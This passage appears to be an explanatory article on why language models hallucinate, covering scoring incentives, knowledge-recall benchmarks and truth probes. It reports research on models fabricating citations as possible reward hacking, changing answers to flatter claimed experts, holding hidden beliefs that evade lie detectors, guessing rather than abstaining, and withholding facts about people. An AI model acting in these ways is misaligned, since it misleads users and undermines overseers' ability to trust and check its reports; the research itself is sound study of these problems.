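The measure is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 when all ten have different meanings. Unlike semantic confidence, it also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. Six answers of "Canberra" and four of "Sydney" give 0.67, but six of "Canberra" and four different other cities give 1.23. A high value is a reason to check the answer or withhold it, and computing the value doesn't require an answer key. The method misses errors that a model repeats, since ten identical false answers also score 0.

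### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training text. The model can be calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. Fifty samples would then give mostly different dates, and its semantic confidence would rightly be low. But a user who asks once sees a single date, worded as fluently as one that appeared a thousand times in the training text, and cannot tell from it that the model's probability is spread over many dates.

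In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a general theorem. They show that generating valid text is at least as hard as the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

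They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The training text contains no errors. They then set up an "Is it valid?" test in which half the cases come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we use its probabilities as a classifier. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

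err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test cases that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

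The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an error above the cut-off or rejecting a valid text below it, and the proof treats them separately. Each error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice its share of the test. For texts below the cut-off, if δ is small, the model assigns about the same total probability as the training distribution does. In the training distribution, all of that probability belongs to valid texts. In the model, each valid text below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and errors must make up the rest.

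The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the birthday of one unseen person shows. There are 365 possible dates, one of them right, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

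Now suppose the model always outputs "I don't know", which counts as valid, while the training text always gives the date. The classifier still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 0.5. But the model gives all its probability to a response that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is then slightly below 0, so the theorem is consistent with the model's error rate of 0.

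Whether a model must hallucinate therefore depends on δ, and training on text tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues argue, much as Nakkiran and colleagues do, that if δ were not 0, multiplying the probability of every text above the cut-off by some constant would reduce the training penalty. δ measures calibration in a special sense, by comparing the model's outputs with the training text. A model that replaces invented dates with "I don't know" is badly calibrated in this sense, even if every percentage it states matches its success rate.

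### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. That share estimates how often a new question will concern somebody who is not in the data at all. The errors need not fall on the birthdays that appear once, which the model may well have memorised.

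The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. To see why it works, we can remove one training example at random and treat it as a new question. The remaining data lack the answer exactly when that fact appeared only once, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then relies on the point that training cannot depend on an answer missing from the data. We could draw the unseen person's birthday at random after training without changing the model, so any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

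The full bound, which holds with probability of at least 99 per cent, is

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the bound is 18 per cent for 100 million examples but only 8 per cent for one million. The rule that 20 per cent of facts seen once means at least 20 per cent errors is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

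An earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, left out prompts and abstention. The newer theorem allows the training text to contain many examples of "I don't know", but it still makes strong assumptions: that the facts are random and independent of one another, that there is one way to write each, and that users ask about them in the same proportions as the training text does. A person's nationality does not fit these assumptions, because a surname can be a clue to it. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, which favors the language model, since false statements in the data would probably raise its error rate.

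Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs, journals and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that these errors occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Similarly, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The network receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted one D.

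### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xing, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable", a stronger conclusion than Kalai and colleagues draw from these theorems. Their preprint limits the claim to base models. For other systems, it gives a simple counterexample of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint, says that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

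Another argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and prove that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. On that definition, "I don't know" seems to count as a hallucination whenever the function gives an answer. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

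A model that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless. A useful assistant has to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't, which depends on its confidence as well as its knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this can be easier for a small model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little must judge whether it knows enough to answer.

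### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues say that it does reduce hallucinations. They attribute the remaining ones to how models are tested, since most tests give a score of 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score even when the model is picking a birthday at random, where q = 1/365.

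A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), then the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6. The examiner can produce the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

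Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank an abstention below an answer with factual errors. The scoring rule can change which model ranks first, as happens with their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6 per cent and wrong on 76.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 per cent and wrong on only 20.8 per cent, because it abstained on most of the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

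GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini partly because it was not told how answers would be scored. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed on almost every question and got 21.8 per cent right, against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

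Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question with and without this consistency check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With check |
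|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When there is a penalty, the check raises every score. The penalty itself causes this reversal, because the check also helped when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it. Stating the penalty in the question made a separate difference, raising Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22.

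With no penalty and an open rubric, the check slightly raised accuracy in all four models, but Kalai and colleagues had changed the procedure for this case. Because abstaining could earn no points, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score on an accuracy test.

Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer was not enough to make them cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a penalty and still guess in conversation.

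### How far grading is to blame

The scoring argument proves what a model should do to maximise its test score, but not how much the tests influence training or how many of an assistant's false answers come from that influence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated a related possibility, that rewarding answers that look well supported might teach models to invent references, because an evaluator who doesn't check them cannot tell false ones from real ones.

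Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open-weight models 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent in post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. But the study had predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model asked for sources produces something that looks like sources. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure at the expense of the measure's purpose, is possible but unproven. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

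Human judgement may be another cause. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement over truth. A 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, argues more broadly that training may reward a plausible falsehood if the grader can't recognise it, even when the model could have given the right answer. A penalty for wrong answers would not help, because the grader would not apply it. The commentary covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction, but this objection also applies to the full argument. Kalai and colleagues do mention that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers.

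The same commentator asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to, even as their benchmark scores rise, if pressure to score well causes hallucination. This may be partly because models that know more need to guess less often. Developers can also train models to abstain despite the pressure from benchmarks. When the commentator asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for Kalai's birthday, both admitted that they did not know. DeepSeek's model invented dates until the commentator explicitly gave it the option to admit ignorance, which it then took. One question is weak evidence, but the result fits the claim that some models guess by default even though they can abstain.

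Xing doubts that companies will want to correct the incentives, because users prefer confident answers and working out whether to answer takes more computing than guessing. The consistency check in the experiment above, for example, requires two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. Neither user preference nor the extra computing affects the statistical argument, however. A doctor or lawyer might also pay for a system that abstains, even if most users of a free chatbot would not.

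### Ranking models that can abstain

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions with the help of an AI agent, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open. A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three measures follow:

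accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent, which implies a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half that accuracy, 16 per cent, but a better net score of about −6, because its hallucination rate was only 26 per cent.

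Scores are now far higher, although a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) currently ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting first on both accuracy, at 79 per cent, and net score, at 67. The difference between the two scores means that the model answers about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of questions it fails to answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57 per cent. About one in eight of the answers it gives is therefore wrong, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

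The leader at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36 per cent and a net score of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31 per cent of questions and had a hallucination rate of about 49 per cent. The questions have since changed, so the comparison is rough, but the best net score seems to have risen because the leading model answers more questions correctly, not because it abstains more readily when it lacks the answer. By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent.

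Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with two invented models shows how the measures can give conflicting results. One invented model answers every question, and the other abstains unless it is almost certain.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or no answer (%) | Net score | Hallucination rate | Net score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 43 |
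| Invented guesser | 82 | 18 | 0 | 64 | 100% | 28 |
| Invented abstainer | 60 | 2 | 38 | 58 | 5% | 54 |

The guesser has the highest accuracy, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, and the abstainer has the lowest hallucination rate. The net score uses a penalty of 1, which suits a user who would accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 suits a user who wants at least 75 per cent confidence, and with that penalty the abstainer has the highest net score.

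The hallucination rate is the hardest of the three to compare across models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that knows more may be left with harder or more misleading questions, so two models' rates can differ partly because of the questions and not only because one model abstains more readily. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that neither model answered correctly.

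## Can a model know a fact that it fails to state?

A model may give a wrong answer on a factual test such as AA-Omniscience because it never encoded the fact, or because it encoded the fact but failed to recall it when asked. More training text can supply a missing fact, but it may do little to help the model recall one already in its weights. To find out whether the model encoded a fact, researchers ask about it in many ways or examine the numbers inside the network.

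### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A language model wrote ten questions about each fact, and the researchers call the resulting benchmark WikiProfile. Take the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club:

- Two questions test encoding. The model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words. It either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
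- Four questions test recall, without the article. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").
- The other four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Each model answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. It passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without reasoning, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. These rules sort facts into five profiles.

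| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four recall questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning, and still 11 to 12 per cent with it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23 per cent in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

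The scoring rules create part of this gap, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact but must pass four to recall it. Suppose a model passes any question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would encode 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but recall only 66 per cent (0.9⁴). The artificial gap is smaller in practice, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. Counting only the direct questions also narrows the gap, but GPT-5 without reasoning still recalled only 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts that way.

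The effect of reasoning is better evidence that some stored facts are hard to reach. Models designed to reason used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. The facts are simple and need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored. They admit that inference from related facts would produce some of the same pattern. The facts for which a model fails both encoding questions are also likely to be the hardest, so any method would recover them less often.

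### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall is worst for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. When it answered without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

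The scoring rules could explain why obscurity appears to harm recall much more than storage in these figures. In the example above, lowering the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent on every question would reduce encoding only from 99 to 96 per cent, but recall from 66 to 41 per cent. The safer conclusion is that a model can often produce an obscure fact in some contexts but not in others.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail to answer when asked what B is, a pattern that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts from direct questions and 74 per cent from reversed ones. Reasoning cut this gap to 2 points.

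In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. This shows that the fact is in the weights. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but the result doesn't show this, because the options let a model use the forward association. Given four bands, it can check each one for a link to the Boardwalk, which it cannot do when it has to produce the band's name unaided.

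### Knowledge or memorised text?

A model that completes a sentence in its original paragraph may only be reciting. The encoding questions allow this by design, and Calderon and colleagues call their approach "encoding-via-memorization". Many people can recall a particular word of a national anthem only by singing the anthem from the beginning. The word is in their memory, but they would fail a quiz question about it.

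If knowing a fact requires giving the same answer under changes that do not affect the fact, a model that needs the original paragraph to answer does not know it. Removing the paragraph does not change where Oasis played. Calderon and colleagues therefore require a model to pass all four recall questions before they say that it knows a fact. Their rule is strict, though, and a model that passes three of the four has much of what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.

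The model may also guess some completions correctly from the paragraph itself. The researchers tried to exclude completions that a reader could guess, but 100 words on a subject may still narrow the choice. Running the same test on articles about events after the model's training could give an estimate of how often it guesses correctly, because it could not have memorized those completions.

### Tracing answers to the training text

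WikiProfile relies on the assumption that the models trained on Wikipedia, since outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, instead studied nanochat, a family of small language models trained entirely on a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. They looked for the answers to 14,180 questions from two existing benchmarks in three steps:

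1. A keyword search finds up to 100 documents for each question.
2. A program keeps the documents that contain the answer as a string of characters.
3. Another language model reads the text around the answer and rejects coincidences. For example, a page that mentions Rihanna does not necessarily reveal whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about.

The training text of a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights supported an answer to 66 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 71 per cent of those in SQuAD, which are about Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions, the model gave the exact answer to 19.6 per cent of the supported questions and 0.8 per cent of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4 and 1.5 per cent. Nearly all its right answers were therefore to supported questions, but it still missed at least four out of five of those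 in each set.

The two larger sizes of nanochat were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. This fits the idea that repetition helps a model learn a fact, although questions with common answers may also be easier for other reasons. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, got almost no questions right, however often the answer appeared.

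Irrelevant text can also interfere with recall. When Gu and colleagues added an unrelated 200-word passage to the prompt, one nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights fell from 22.6 to 19.4 per cent accuracy on supported Natural Questions, as judged by another language model. The weights had not changed, so the lost answers were failures of recall. NanoKnow cannot separate failures of encoding from failures of recall on the questions that nanochat missed even without the passage. Giving the model the opening of each supporting document, as in WikiProfile, would help to separate them.

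### What a model volunteers

Both benchmarks test only the facts that an examiner chose to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduced BeQu, which instead asks a model to list everything it knows about a person, place or other subject. Another language model compares the list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. Coverage (called recall in the paper) is the share of the sources' facts that appear in the model's list. Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 subjects in September and October 2026.

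| Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

No model covered more than 35 per cent of the reference facts, but the models may have known more than they stated. The reference lists contain about 110 facts per subject, while the prompt says that 5 or 10 may be enough for a less popular subject. Claude Opus 4.6 listed 11 statements per subject at its lowest reasoning setting and 23 at its highest, and its coverage rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent. Much of what it left out at the lowest setting was evidently available to it. But its precision fell from 85.3 to 76.9 per cent, so some of the extra statements were probably guesses.

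Post-training may also teach a model to withhold facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to describe people.

A detailed list does not prove knowledge either. When the researchers asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait, GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

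### How a probe reads the network

If researchers have access to a model's weights, they can look for a fact without waiting for the model to state it. As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from these numbers. Training a linear probe takes five steps:

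1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each statement through the language model, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the activations h at the last token in one layer.
3. Subtract the average activations μ, so that only the differences between statements remain.
4. Choose a list of weights w that makes p = σ(w · (h − μ)) high for true statements and low for false ones. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.
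5. Test the probe on held-out statements.

For example, if each token had only two activations, w might be (2, −1). A statement with h − μ = (1, 0.5) would get z = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe would give it an 82 per cent probability of being true. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along w raises that probability.

A probe can score well even if the language model does not represent truth. With 4,096 adjustable weights, a probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, so it may be learning the task by itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task, where the labels are unconnected with truth. For example, they might give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts truth, its high score is weak evidence that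 the language model represents truth.

As another check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without any activations, and compared them with published truth probes. On most sets of statements, the wording classifiers did little better than chance. In one comparison, the classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. It got every test statement wrong, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes a "larger than" statement true makes the matching "smaller than" statement false.

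The published probe for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights scored 7 per cent on that test, so it behaved much like the wording classifier. The probe for the version with 70 billion weights scored 55 per cent, which is barely above chance but far above the 0 per cent that wording alone achieves, so the larger model's activations added information beyond the wording. The same score can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how well a classifier could score without the model.

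### Looking for truth without labels

People can label statements as true or false only if they already know which ones are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, so a good truth probe should give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1. Before training the probe, they subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise the probe could have just detected the last word.

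For each pair, the training penalty is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises inconsistent probabilities. The second prevents the probe from answering 50 per cent to everything, which would be perfectly consistent.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

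Across ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also showed one model a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggested that a model could contain the right answer even when it gave a wrong one.

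But the penalty does not distinguish truth from other properties. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any property that divides questions into two groups can reduce it to 0. For example, let p⁺ be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it does not, and let p⁻ be 1 − p⁺. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total penalty is 0.

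The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, a language model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion. A model may represent many opinions besides what it treats as true, and checking for consistency cannot tell them apart, because Alice's opinions can be consistent too.

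### When does an internal state count as a belief?

A probe trained on labelled statements may still detect something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their earlier tests of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on such statements. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the tests included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Researchers can add negations to the training data, but other confusions are harder to remove. Any statement uncontroversial enough to label is also likely to be widely believed and easy to verify online, and a probe may detect either of those properties instead of truth.

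Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Otherwise it could not help to explain the model's success.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and it should also work for combinations of statements.
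- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

The use criterion separates a belief from information that is merely present in the model. A probe might detect an essay writer's nationality from the model's activations even if the model's output did not depend on it. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the output changes as expected.

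### Do truth probes work on new topics?

Recent truth probes are usually accurate on the kind of statement they trained on, so the other criteria are more interesting to test. To test coherence, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities and then applied them to negated ones. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but in the middle layers they handled negation well. The early-layer probes had apparently learned something about the form of the sentence, so a study that examines only one layer can reach the wrong conclusion.

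The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but generally failed on other kinds of task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those exam questions, so the choice of training examples evidently matters. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to retrieve a fact, and fail when it must count or calculate first.

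In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by removing shortcuts such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was correct. They paired half of the right answers with "True" and half with "False", and did the same for the wrong answers, so neither the answer nor the added word alone showed whether the word was correct.

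A probe can still score well under this design without detecting truth. Suppose 70 per cent of right answers are short and 70 per cent of wrong ones are long. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be right 70 per cent of the time. The non-linear probes in the study are flexible enough to learn such a rule. Tests on new data are therefore more informative than the design itself, because a shortcut that works on one set of questions may fail on another. In three small models, probes trained on one trivia set had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about more obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but an AUROC of 0.57 is little better than guessing.

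Truth probes are less reliable when a model has a reason to say something other than the truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. They then collected cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary statements could barely detect these changes, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues count the changed answers as lies, but some might be honest deference to an expert, and then there would be no lie for the probe to detect.

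A probe trained on all the kinds of statement worked well on all of them, so the activations contain a general truth direction. But the probe was not tested on new topics, and the direction did poorly on the use criterion. Pushing the activations along subject-specific directions made the model more confident in right answers, while pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the direction that best satisfied uniformity to produce truthful answers.

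Role-play raises the problem of Alice's opinions again. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

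In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that read the models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

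### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe has an easier job if it only has to compare possible answers to one question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such comparisons to measure hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model encodes but does not express. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often a score ranked the right answer higher:

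K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

Some of the scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other facts. The probe had the highest K for every model and every kind of fact. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output score's, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma.

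One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But both right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") repeat a word from the question, so a probe that merely favoured such answers would also have ranked all eight correctly.

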